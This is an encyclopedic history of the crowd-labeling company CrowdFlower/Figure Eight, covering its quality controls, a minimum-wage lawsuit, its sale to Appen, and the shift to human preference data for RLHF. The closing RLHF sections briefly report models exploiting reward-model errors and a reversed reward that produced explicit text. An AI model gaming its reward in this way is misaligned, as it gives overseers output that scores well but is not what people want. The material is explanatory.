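# CrowdFlower and Figure Eight in the history of the AI data-labeling industry

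## Paying an online crowd to label data, 2005–2016

CrowdFlower was a San Francisco company that split customers' large, repetitive jobs, such as sorting documents by subject or checking shop addresses, into tasks of a few minutes or less. It paid an online crowd to do them, often at a few cents per task. Lukas Biewald and Chris Van Pelt founded the company in December 2007 as Dolores Labs and launched it under the name CrowdFlower in 2009. It was renamed Figure Eight in 2018, and the Australian firm Appen bought it in 2019.

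Its business is part of the history of artificial intelligence because many AI systems learn from human judgments of this kind. A label is a judgment attached to a piece of data, such as the word "cat" attached to a photo.

### Labels and supervised learning

Suppose a developer wants a program that picks out photos of cats. Nobody has managed to write rules that cover every breed, pose and lighting condition, so the developer uses supervised learning, which trains a model on examples already labeled with the right answer. People first label several thousand photos "cat" or "no cat". The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes in the pixels of a photo and returns a score between 0 and 1, which the developer reads as the probability that the photo shows a cat.

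The adjustable numbers start out random, so the scores are useless at first. The training software scores a labeled photo, compares the score with the label, and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. If a photo labeled "cat" scored 0.3, the shift raises its score a little. After many passes through the collection, the scores also become useful for photos outside it. The developer checks this on a second set of labeled photos that were not used in training.

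A developer needs labels to train and test a model, and wrong labels harm both. In the early 2000s, labels were slow and expensive to get. Large search companies used contractors to judge search results, and graduate students often labeled their own data. Crowd labeling, which splits the job into small paid tasks that many people do online, was cheaper.

### Amazon Mechanical Turk

Amazon ran the first large marketplace for such tasks, Mechanical Turk, from 2005 until its closure in 2026. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited*, Amazon's site had tens of thousands of duplicate product pages, and engineers gave up on writing software to find them. Venky Harinarayan, an Amazon manager, designed a system that divided the catalog into small batches and sent them over the internet to people, who could spot duplicates easily. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, then turned the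 system into a service for other businesses. Amazon named it after an eighteenth-century chess "machine" with a human player hidden inside.

*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) describes how Amazon's system worked. A requester, the customer who posted and paid for tasks, wrote a short form with one or more questions, which Amazon called a Human Intelligence Task. The requester set the reward and the number of different accounts that should answer each form, and could also set an entry condition, such as a minimum share of previously accepted work. Workers chose which tasks to do and how many. The requester then approved or rejected each result and could add a bonus, while Amazon handled the payments.

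For the cat photos, a requester might post 10,000 pictures, ask for three workers on each and offer five cents a judgment. The workers' pay would come to $1,500, and Amazon's commission, 10 percent in this period, would add $150.

Requesters held most of the power. According to The Nation's *How Crowdworkers Became the Ghosts in the Digital Machine*, they set a fixed rate that workers could only accept or decline. Requesters could reject work without paying for it or explaining why, and still keep it. Each rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, which could limit their access to later tasks. Amazon said its role was to process payments, and it refused to settle disputes.

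### From Powerset to CrowdFlower

Biewald first used crowd labor as a buyer. After working on search rankings at Yahoo, he joined Powerset, a startup building a search engine for questions in ordinary language, which Microsoft later bought. In *Crowdsourcing Repetitive Tasks*, he told Sramana Mitra (2011) that he wanted a million judgments of whether a search result was good or bad to train the ranking system. Powerset had nobody to do this work, which contractors had done at Yahoo. Biewald warned his boss that collecting the data would take six months, then put the task online at five cents a judgment and received a large part of the data overnight. This is his own recollection and the figures are round, but the price is plausible for the time. A million judgments at that rate would cost $50,000.

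Van Pelt designed the look of Powerset's search pages and had been asking colleagues one at a time which version they preferred. Biewald got him a thousand opinions from the crowd. In *Publicyte Interviews Lukas Biewald CEO Of Crowdflower*, Biewald told Drapeau that both men had worked extensively with Mechanical Turk at Powerset. Biewald also urged other companies backed by Powerset's investors to try it. He kept setting up the same arrangements for managing quality and speed, and Mitra reports that he concluded this work could be the basis of a company.

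The two left Powerset at the end of 2007, paid their own way, and spent about a year working out what to tell customers. Large companies hesitated to hand an important process to strangers on the internet, so the first buyers were other startups. One was Scribd, a document-sharing site with three people in its office, which needed millions of uploaded documents sorted into categories. Boing Boing (2008) listed three more early jobs:

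- reading stock-market message boards and marking posts as buy, hold or sell
- extracting prices from shopping sites
- judging whether a web page was relevant to a search query

The last of these was much the same work Biewald had needed done at Powerset. The founders came to think that "Dolores Labs" sounded too much like a research project, and relaunched as CrowdFlower at the TechCrunch50 startup conference in 2009. Roizen (2010) reported in *Crowdflower helps you earn extra bucks* that the company raised $5 million from two venture capital firms in January 2010 and that 200,000 people had found tasks through it. Biewald's own figures were 10,000 workers at the time of the Scribd job and a little over a million by 2011. A count of everyone who has ever done a task is a poor guide to how many were active on a given day.

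Anybody could post tasks on Mechanical Turk directly, so CrowdFlower had to offer something more, including a fixed price. Biewald told Mitra that CrowdFlower quoted a price per finished unit and covered whatever it cost to produce. His example was a directory of convenience stores. One worker looks for the store's website and a second checks the answer. If they find nothing, a third telephones the store, and as a last resort a fourth visits in person. Each step costs more than the one before. CrowdFlower made money if most of the stores were online and could lose money if workers had to call them all.

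To control quality, CrowdFlower also tracked each worker's accuracy and gave better-paid work to those who did well. It measured accuracy partly by mixing in "gold questions", tasks whose answers it already knew.

CrowdFlower said in later litigation that 226 outside websites, including Mechanical Turk, supplied it with workers. Some of these sites served online gamers, who did tasks in return for game credits. Customers dealt only with CrowdFlower and did not need to know where the workers came from.

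### Measuring the crowd against experts

In 2008, it was an open question whether untrained strangers could produce labels good enough for research. Rion Snow, Brendan O'Connor, Daniel Jurafsky and Andrew Ng tested this on five language tasks for which expert labels already existed. They asked for ten answers to every item on Mechanical Turk and compared them with the experts' labels. They paid $25.82 for a total of 21,690 labels.

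| Task | What workers judged | Labels | Cost | Result with ten workers per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Strength of six emotions in a news headline, and its overall tone | 7,000 | $2.00 | Better than one expert on every scale except fear |
| Word similarity | How close two words are in meaning | 300 | $0.20 | Correlation of 0.952 with established ratings; an earlier study reached 0.958 |
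| Entailment | Whether one sentence follows from another | 8,000 | $8.00 | 89.7% correct; experts agreed with each other 91% to 96% of the time |
| Order of events | Which of two events came first | 4,620 | $13.86 | 94% agreement; no expert figure for comparison |
| Word sense | Which of three meanings "president" has | 1,770 | $1.76 | 99.4% correct; the one miss was an error in the expert label |

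The best-known result comes from the emotion task, in which six experts had rated the same headlines as the workers. Snow and colleagues measured how closely one expert's ratings tracked the average of the other five, then averaged the ratings of groups of two to ten workers. Across all the scales, it took four workers to track the experts at least as well as a single expert did.

That number is an average from one task, though people often quote it as if it held for labeling in general. Within that task, two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short. The other four tasks have no comparable figure.

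Snow and colleagues also showed that weighting workers' votes by their reliability can improve accuracy. A simple majority vote counts careful and careless workers equally, so they used items with known answers to estimate how reliable each worker was. In the simplest version, for yes-or-no questions, a worker who is right with probability *a* gets a vote of weight log(*a* / (1 − *a*)). With natural logarithms, a worker who is right 90% of the time has a weight of about 2.2 and one who is right 60% of the time about 0.4, so one of the first outvotes five of the second. A worker who guesses at random has a weight of zero. They used a fuller version, which estimates a separate error rate for each possible answer, and it raised accuracy by an average of 4 percentage points on entailment and 3.4 on the order of events.

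In a last experiment, the team used the labels to train a simple program to predict emotions from headlines, once with a single expert's labels and once with one crowd worker's label per headline. The version trained on crowd labels did better on five of the seven scales. The team suggested this might be because a single expert brings one consistent bias to the whole set, while several workers have different biases that partly cancel out. However, both versions predicted poorly, and they learned from only 100 headlines.

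The paper had ties to the business it supported. Its first page lists O'Connor's affiliation as Dolores Labs, and in the acknowledgments the team thanks the company for its support and Biewald for discussions. The comparison with labels from outside experts is still a fair test, and the team published its data. But the tasks were short questions with a fixed set or range of answers, the kind of work most likely to suit a crowd.

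### Samasource and Appen

Leila Janah founded Samasource, a nonprofit that sold similar work, in San Francisco in 2008. She called the work "microwork" and presented it as a way out of poverty. Samasource took large data jobs from companies, broke them into small tasks, and gave them to people in poor countries who had basic English and a few weeks of training. It chose workers partly for where they lived, which was incidental on Mechanical Turk, and its customers were paying in part for that choice.

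CrowdFlower and Samasource worked together early on. In 2009 refugees in Kenya did small tasks through them, while iPhone owners volunteered to check the answers in an app called Give Work. After the January 2010 earthquake in Haiti, the partners tried to bring the same kind of work there. Samasource, later called Sama, became a for-profit company in 2019 and announced its liquidation in 2026.

The linguist Julie Vonwiller founded Appen, the oldest of these companies, in Sydney in 1996 to supply speech and language data to companies building speech recognition. This work required people with particular languages or accents, so Appen recruited workers for each project. Recruiting workers takes longer than assembling an open crowd, but it gives the buyer more say over who does the work, which matters more for transcribing a dialect than for identifying cats in photos.

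### Low pay and *Otey v. CrowdFlower*

Crowd labeling was cheap largely because the workers earned so little. A December 2017 research paper cited by IEEE Spectrum put the median wage on Mechanical Turk at about $2 an hour and found that only 4% of workers earned more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. In a 2010 interview with O'Reilly Media, quoted in Essif's *The Sub-Subminimum Wage*, Biewald called accusations of exploitation "totally fair criticisms" and said he thought there should be a minimum wage. He had also said publicly that CrowdFlower's workers sometimes averaged $2 to $3 an hour.

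He argued that the work was open to anyone, whatever their sex, nationality or income, and that people did it when and how they chose. Some workers agreed. The Nation interviewed Rachael Jones, a Minnesota mother who had lost a physically demanding medical job after a neck injury. She made about $8 an hour on Mechanical Turk, could stay home with her children, and feared that a ruling against CrowdFlower would destroy her livelihood. But Jones had completed 110,000 tasks and held special qualifications. Stephanie Costello, who had relied on the site since losing an office job in 2008, said that in a good month she earned about $150 a week for sixty hours of work, or $2.50 an hour. Jones valued the flexibility, but it does not explain why the hourly rate had to be so low, and the freedom to decline a task meant little to people like Costello who could find no other work.

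Christopher Otey, of Astoria, Oregon, had done CrowdFlower tasks through Mechanical Turk. He sued the company, Biewald and Van Pelt in federal court in San Francisco for paying less than the minimum wage. The parties' stipulation in *Otey v. Crowdflower, Inc. et al* gives the filing date as 26 October 2012. Mary Greth became the second named plaintiff. CrowdFlower denied any wrongdoing and, as Erik Neumann reported for Mission Local, said it had no idea who Otey was.

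The central question was whether CrowdFlower's workers were employees or independent contractors, because the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal wage law, guarantees a minimum wage only to employees. Every worker had to accept an agreement that ruled out an employment relationship, but such a clause does not decide a worker's legal status, which depends on how much control the company has in practice. The plaintiffs pointed out that CrowdFlower gave detailed instructions, told workers about errors as they made them, and moved weaker performers to lower-paid tasks or shut them out.

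In August 2013 Judge Jon Tigar of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the suit to go forward provisionally on behalf of everyone who had done CrowdFlower tasks in the United States in the previous three years. His order in *Otey v. Crowdflower, Inc. et al* (2013) recorded that only about half of the workers received cash, at roughly $1 to $2 an hour, and that the rest received game credits and similar rewards. Those figures need some care because they rest on company documents and statements that the plaintiffs had selected, at a stage where the standard of proof is lenient. CrowdFlower asked the judge to reconsider two factual sentences in the order. He declined in September and left a full examination of the facts for later.

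That examination never took place, because the parties settled. Tigar rejected their first two agreements. He objected to the second partly because it would have returned unclaimed money to CrowdFlower and partly because he lacked evidence that a larger judgment would ruin the company. He approved a third version in July 2015, after reading an accountant's sealed statement on CrowdFlower's finances.

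CrowdFlower agreed to pay $585,507. About half, an estimated $297,673, was for the workers, and a quarter was for their lawyers. The class consisted of workers in the United States who had earned at least $5 from CrowdFlower tasks on Mechanical Turk since October 2009. It had an estimated 19,992 members, so the average payment came to roughly $15. Payments depended on past earnings and would range from $2.09 to $3,230.49 if everyone took part. If the smallest payment corresponds to the $5 minimum, workers were to receive about 42 cents for every dollar they had earned, and the average member had earned around $36 over more than five years.

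Workers who had come through the other websites got nothing, although they kept the right to sue. The lawyers explained that only Mechanical Turk could reliably identify its workers, and even there more than 3,000 people had registered without a full legal name. In its final changes, in January 2016, the court dropped 300 people whose earnings were below $5 after Amazon's fee, and raised the budget for administering the payments from $70,000 to $98,898.

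The settlement did not decide whether the workers were employees, and no court had ruled on the question. To approve the agreement, Tigar had only to find that the dispute over the wage law was genuine and that the agreement resolved it fairly. Members who cashed their checks gave up their federal wage claims for the period, and Otey and Greth agreed not to do any more crowd work for CrowdFlower.

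## How CrowdFlower checked answers, and its sale to Appen, 2010–2020

In the wage suit, the plaintiffs cited CrowdFlower's close supervision as a sign that its workers were employees. Customers were paying for that supervision. Almost anyone could join the crowd, and CrowdFlower knew little about its members, so it had to judge them by their answers.

### A job from start to finish

To have the 10,000 photos labeled "cat" or "no cat", the customer uploads them, writes instructions, and picks out some photos with known answers as gold questions. The customer also decides how many workers should label each photo and how accurate they must be.

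New workers start with a quiz made up only of gold questions, and anyone who scores below a threshold, such as 70%, cannot continue. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) describes a CrowdFlower job in which workers who failed the quiz were not paid for their time.

Workers who pass move on to the real photos, with more gold questions hidden among them. If a worker gets one wrong, the software shows the right answer and explains it. CrowdFlower used known answers during the job to teach honest workers and remove the others, whereas Snow and colleagues had used them only afterwards, to correct for careless workers.

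Each gold question also updates the worker's trust score, which is the share of gold questions the worker has answered correctly. A worker whose score drops too low gets a warning to reread the instructions and then loses access to the job. The job stays open until every photo has enough answers from workers who are still trusted.

To choose the final label, the software adds up the trust scores behind each answer. Suppose a worker with a trust score of 0.9 says "cat" and two workers with scores of 0.6 each say "no cat". The totals are 0.9 and 1.2, so "no cat" wins. The software reports the winning answer's share of the total, 1.2/2.1 = 0.57, to the customer as "confidence".

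### Where the arithmetic breaks down

If three workers are each right 80% of the time, at least two of them are right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. With five workers the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

This holds only if the workers make their mistakes independently. Suppose one photo in ten shows a lynx that every worker mistakes for a cat, and each worker labels eight-ninths of the other photos correctly. Each worker is still right 80% of the time overall, but a majority of three is now right only 86.9% of the time, and adding more workers cannot raise that above 90%. Gold questions help only if the customer has noticed the problem and included some lynx photos among them.

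The entry quiz has its own weak points. With ten yes-or-no questions and a pass mark of seven, someone who guesses at random passes 17% of the time, and a worker whose true accuracy is 80% fails 12% of the time. Doubling the quiz's length with the same 70% pass mark cuts these figures to about 6% and 9%, but workers then spend longer on a test that may pay nothing. The 17% also assumes that cheats guess at random. Someone who has got the answers from another worker, or has noticed that most of them are "no", will do much better.

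A confidence of 0.57 in the weighted vote does not mean a 57% chance of being right. If the three workers err independently and both answers were equally likely to begin with, "cat" has a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and "no cat" has a weight of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. "Cat" therefore has an 80% chance of being right, so the simple sum produced the less likely answer. The logarithmic weights that Snow and colleagues used would have produced "cat".

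The threshold made this rare in practice. If every remaining worker has a trust score of at least 0.7, any two scores add up to at least 1.4, while a lone dissenter's score is at most 1.0. A weighted vote among three workers on a yes-or-no question therefore always matches the plain majority. The same is true of a vote among five. Trust scores based on ten questions are also imprecise. A worker whose true accuracy is 70% gets nine or more right 15% of the time.

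### How the mix of gold questions biases workers

Le and colleagues, most of whom worked at CrowdFlower, tested whether gold questions could push workers toward the same mistakes. They showed workers a shopping query and a product from a large online retailer, and asked them to label the product "matching", "not matching", "off topic" or "spam". For the query "iphone", an iPhone matches but an iPhone case does not. The retailer's experts had already judged the products, and had rated 82.67% of those in the test set "not matching".

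The team assigned 255 workers at random to five versions of the job, which differed only in their gold questions. The job paid 20 cents for 25 search results. Of the 255 workers, 116 passed the quiz.

| Gold questions with the answer "not matching" | Gold questions with the answer "matching" | Workers who passed the quiz | Average accuracy of a single worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 72.7% | 19 | 69.0% |
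| 23.3% | 58% | 18 | 70.8% |
| 47.3% | 45.3% | 25 | 74.9% |
| 56% | 34.7% | 37 | 76.3% |
| 84% | 12.7% | 17 | 79.0% |

Individual workers did best when the gold questions had nearly the same mix as the real data. The majority vote of five workers was most accurate, at 87.67%, with the balanced mix in the third row. In the last row it was 85% accurate, only slightly better than answering "not matching" every time.

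Le and colleagues concluded that workers notice which answer is common and start to expect it. This helps a single worker, because the common answer is usually right, but it makes workers miss the same unusual items. A rough calculation, which assumes two possible answers although the real task had four, supports this explanation. If five workers with the accuracy in the last row erred independently, their majority would be right 93% of the time, 8 points above the actual figure. For the balanced group, the gap is only about 2 points.

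Each result in the experiment comes from only 17 to 37 workers, and Le and colleagues report no test of whether the differences could be due to chance. Some workers may also have done earlier versions of the job, in which about 80% of the items were "matching".

They also warned against treating agreement as proof of quality. Workers may agree because they are right, but also because they share a cultural bias, read an ambiguous question the same way, or copy each other.

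### Making gold questions automatically

Making a balanced set of gold questions by hand takes a lot of work. Someone has to find enough examples of the rare answers, check them, and write an explanation for each. The set also becomes less useful over time because people who return to a job can learn the answers, so Le and colleagues used fresh gold questions in their experiment.

In *Programmatic Gold* (2011), David Oleson and colleagues at CrowdFlower proposed getting around this by generating test questions with software. They started with records known to be correct and had the software insert the kinds of errors workers were missing. For example, it could replace a shop's web address with another shop's. Because the software inserted the error, it can explain the mistake to any worker who approves the listing. A few thousand correct listings can supply too many questions for workers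 to memorize easily.

Oleson and colleagues, who were evaluating their own company's product, reported that the method reduced the manual work of running a job and improved the results. The method can only insert errors that somebody has thought of. It suits facts that software can change cleanly, such as an address or a telephone number, but is of little use for questions of judgment, such as whether a remark is insulting.

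### Personal attacks on Wikipedia

For *Ex Machina* (2016), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon asked CrowdFlower's workers whether comments from Wikipedia discussion pages contained a personal attack or harassment. They tested several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement among the workers.

The finished collection had 115,737 comments, each labeled by at least ten people. The 4,053 workers made well over a million judgments, or about 285 per person. A random sample supplied 37,611 of the comments, and most workers saw an attack in only 0.9% of these. To get more examples, the team added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, and most workers saw an attack in 16.9% of those.

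Workers had to score at least 70% on a ten-question quiz, and about one in ten of the items they saw afterwards was a gold question. The quiz removed only about the worst 2% of workers. It was balanced between attacks and harmless comments, which mattered for the reason Le and colleagues had found. A worker who always answered "not an attack" would have agreed with the majority on 88% of the real comments but got about half the quiz wrong.

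Agreement among the workers was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is low, probably more because people disagree about what counts as an attack than because the workers were careless. In *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018), 40 undergraduates marked the attacks in a sample of the same comments and reached only 0.53.

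Wulczyn and colleagues used this disagreement in training their models. They trained one set on the majority answer, which doesn't distinguish a comment that everyone finds insulting from one that divides people six to four. They trained another set on the share of workers who saw an attack, so that a comment flagged by seven people out of ten counted as 0.7. The second set predicted that share better and, to the team's surprise, was also slightly better at predicting the majority answer.

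They then compared a model with groups of workers, using 8,000 comments with 20 labels each. For each comment, they used ten labels to set the answer to predict and formed groups of different sizes from the other ten. The model predicted the answer better than a group of three workers did. The team used it to score all 63 million comments in its collection, far more than it could have paid people to read. At the cutoff chosen for the analysis, however, the crowd had judged that 37% of the comments the model flagged were not attacks.

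Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledged that the crowd's idea of an attack may also differ from that of Wikipedia's editors. A similar problem arose in another CrowdFlower job on Wikipedia comments, described in *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018). The researchers wanted only attacks on other people in the conversation, but in trial runs many workers also counted attacks on groups or on Wikipedia itself. Each comment went to three workers, and a majority vote would not have corrected a misreading that many workers shared.

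Jigsaw, the Google unit where Thain and Dixon worked, likely used the Wikipedia labels to train Perspective, a service that scores how toxic a comment is. This is an inference from the shared staff and from the collection itself, which also included labels for toxicity. *Ex Machina* describes a separate model and does not mention Perspective. Jigsaw released Perspective in 2017, and researchers later used it to test how often language models produce abusive text.

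### Machine-assisted labeling and Scale AI

From 2015, CrowdFlower added machine learning to its product. A model trained on the first batch of labels can label the easy items in the rest, leaving people to label those for which its confidence is low. In video, a worker can draw a box around a car in one frame, let software track the car through the next frames, and correct the box when it drifts. The company said that these tools could produce training data up to 50 times faster than people alone. That figure is for the best case, and workers who only check suggested boxes may let small errors through.

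Self-driving cars created large-scale demand for this kind of work. Developers needed people to outline every vehicle, pedestrian and lane marking in recordings from cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Missing a pedestrian is a more serious error than sorting a document badly, and drawing a tight box in three dimensions takes more training than deciding whether an image contains a cat.

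Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded Scale AI in San Francisco in 2016 and soon concentrated on this market. Scale sold labeling as a managed service. Customers sent in their recordings and got back finished labels, while Scale recruited and trained the workers and checked their work. CrowdFlower also ran projects for customers, but by then its main product was software, sold by annual subscription, that customers used to design and monitor their own jobs. In August 2019 Scale raised $100 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion.

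CrowdFlower renamed itself Figure Eight in April 2018 but still depended on a crowd of workers supplied by a network of outside labor partners.

### What Appen paid

Appen (2019) announced on 11 March 2019 that it would buy Figure Eight for $175 million, plus up to $125 million the following year. The often-quoted price of $300 million includes the maximum second payment. That payment, an earn-out, depended on how much Figure Eight's subscription revenue grew in 2019. Appen expected the earn-out to be $60 million to $80 million.

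Figure Eight's revenue had grown by more than 50% a year since 2015, reaching A$42 million (about $31 million) in 2018. The company had around 107 employees and almost 200 customers. Appen did not expect it to make an operating profit until the second half of 2020.

In its press release, Appen (2019) credited Figure Eight with 325 million human judgments in 2018 and more than ten billion over its history. Ten billion judgments over eleven years is an average of about 900 million a year. Either the volume had fallen sharply by 2018 or the company had changed how it counted.

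Appen had a crowd of over a million people and long experience managing them, but it wanted better labeling software. It also wanted Figure Eight's subscription revenue, which was steadier than payment per project, and customers in new industries. Five technology companies supplied 88.2% of Appen's revenue in 2019, and few of Figure Eight's customers were already buying from Appen.

Figure Eight did badly in the first months after the sale. According to Slator's *Appen Revenues Rise 60% to USD 165m in H1 2019*, fewer customers renewed their subscriptions in the second quarter than before, and some large deals were delayed. Mark Brayan, Appen's chief executive, told The West Australian that the sale had "distracted" Figure Eight's staff and that the company had lost some business as a result.

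Appen reported in *High Performance Underpinned by Strong Organic Growth* (2020) that Figure Eight had "rebounded to high growth". Figure Eight's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, rose 25%, from A$27 million at the end of 2018 to A$33.7 million at the end of 2019. It had grown by more than 65% a year in the previous three years.

Appen settled the earn-out in 2020 for a correspondingly small A$39.04 million, or about $24 million, well under half of the lowest amount it had expected. With the first payment of $175 million, the total price was about $199 million, roughly two-thirds of the figure usually quoted. Appen's 2019 accounts list the first payment as A$233.8 million, net of Figure Eight's cash. Appen also recorded A$8.4 million over the two years for share awards tied to the deal.

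In the accounts, Appen also valued the software it had bought at A$70.5 million, the customer relationships at A$7.7 million and the brand at less than A$1 million. It recorded another A$203.5 million as goodwill, the part of a purchase price that a buyer cannot assign to specific assets.

### The platform under Appen

Appen completed the purchase on 2 April 2019, and by 18 April it had opened its own crowd to Figure Eight's customers (Appen, 2019). Figure Eight ran as a largely separate division until the end of that year. Appen then merged it into the rest of the business and renamed the software the Appen annotation platform.

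By August 2020, four of Appen's five major customers were using it, according to Brayan in The Motley Fool's *Appen share price on watch after delivering a strong half year result* (2020). One of them had signed a contract worth $80 million a year, more than twice Figure Eight's 2018 revenue and over three-quarters of the $103 million that Appen's customers had committed to spend each year.

The software was therefore being used on a much larger scale than under its founders, mostly for companies that Appen already served. Appen won 136 new customers in 2020, but many were small. Its five largest customers supplied 88.9% of its revenue that year, slightly more than in the year it bought Figure Eight.

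## From labels to human preferences, 2017–2022

Around the time Appen bought Figure Eight, AI laboratories began paying workers for a different kind of judgment, picking the best of two or more outputs from a model. These recorded choices, known as preference data, helped OpenAI turn a program that only continued text into one that followed instructions.

### Why gold questions stop working

Whoever sets up the cat job can look at a photo and know the answer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a harder case. A team at OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later released ChatGPT, hired people to compare summaries of posts on the discussion site Reddit.

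In one post, a woman dreaded trying on wedding dresses without a mother beside her and feared crying in front of her future mother-in-law. She was also having trouble with her bridal party. Summary A covered both problems but wrongly claimed that she had doubts about trying on dresses at all. Summary B was accurate but mentioned only the crying. Four labelers chose A and three chose B.

If this pair had been a gold question, three or four honest people would have failed it, depending on who wrote the answer. A customer can still use pairs in which one summary is nonsense to check whether workers are paying attention, but those pairs don't show how people weigh accuracy against completeness, which is what the customer wants to know.

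For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues first tried marks out of ten, but found that two good labelers often used the scale differently. If most marks were 7s and 8s, a careless worker could fool the quality checks with a simple strategy. Marks also drifted as the model changed.

### RLHF step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce outputs that people are likely to prefer. The best-known early version is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3, its 2020 language model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain that GPT-3 needed the extra training because it had learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. When they asked GPT-3 for a story in French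 about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories.

In the first step, people write demonstrations, which are good answers to a range of prompts. The developer trains the model on them by supervised learning.

Next, the model writes several answers to one prompt and a person ranks them. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so a labeler supplies many comparisons after reading the prompt once.

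The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The training software compares each prediction with the person's choice and calculates a loss:

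loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model gives A a 0.73 chance of winning. If the person chose A, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the person chose B, it is −log 0.27 = 1.31. The software raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the other, and it makes a larger change if the person chose B, because the model gave B the lower chance. Only the gap matters, so scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same results. If people split 73 to 27 over many similar pairs, a gap of 1 fits their choices best. The reward model can therefore record disagreement as a small gap, much as Wulczyn and colleagues recorded it by training on the share of workers who judged a comment to be an attack.

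The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers so that nobody has to read them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ziegler and colleagues used at most 60,000 human choices to guide two million practice answers.

The reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model can learn to exploit its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty of β × log(p_new / p_old) from the reward model's score, where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new model and the original would write the answer. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main runs, so an answer that had become 100 times more likely lost 0.23 points. When they weakened the penalty, labelers liked the summaries better at first, then less. Eventually the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that people liked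 less.

### Video games and simulated robots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a modern AI system could learn from people's choices with a modest amount of human work. The team, from OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, hid from the system the scores of seven Atari games and the usual measure of success in eight simulated robot tasks. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one in which "better things happen". They could also answer "tie" or "can't tell", and took an average of three to five seconds per pair.

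With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true measure. The games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score because people rewarded any progress toward overtaking. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run. The researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, but they made those comparisons themselves.

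Christiano and colleagues thanked several contractors by name but did not name a firm that supplied them. The researchers estimated that one game required about five hours of labor, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and $25 of computing.

The contractors had to keep comparing clips while the system trained. When the team collected comparisons only at the start, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score, so it played endless rallies. The early clips had covered too little of the game to train the reward model well.

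### Labelers who rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the method to language, using workers from Scale AI. The workers compared four texts at a time and chose the best. About 5,000 choices were enough to teach a model to continue a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. People preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time for the cheerful style and 86% for the descriptive one.

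For summaries, the team used 60,000 labeler choices for each of two collections, Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. But the model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Labelers slightly preferred an even cruder method, copying the first three sentences.

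Labelers had instructions to penalize false statements but none about copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries per model from each collection and found that 26 and 29 of the model's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained on human-written summaries. The labelers therefore had a reason to prefer copied text, but some may also have used copying as a quick test of accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labelers were judging a different kind of quality from the one the researchers had wanted.

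Scale had tried to keep a form of gold question. It taught the task to a few trusted labelers, kept the items on which several of them agreed, and mixed those into the freelancers' work. Freelancers who did badly on them lost access. This replaces a known answer with a consensus, so if the trusted labelers share a shortcut, the test will favor workers who use it too. Answers also went into training almost at once, so by the time Scale identified a poor worker, the model might already have learned from that person's choices.

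In one run, a coding error reversed the reward. Labelers had instructions to reject sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that while the researchers slept. The researchers later suggested giving labelers a way to stop training, like the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line.

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that study, supervised their labelers much more closely. They recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling services, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid by the hour rather than per comparison. During paid training, new labelers saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers. They also asked labelers to write down what they thought each summary meant before reading the post, which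 exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it.

This produced 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries and took thousands of hours of labeling. People preferred summaries from a model trained on these comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only on written examples, the figure was 43%. Longer summaries explain part of the gain, but people still preferred the summaries from the team's best model about 65% of the time after a correction for length. The team's reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

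### InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant

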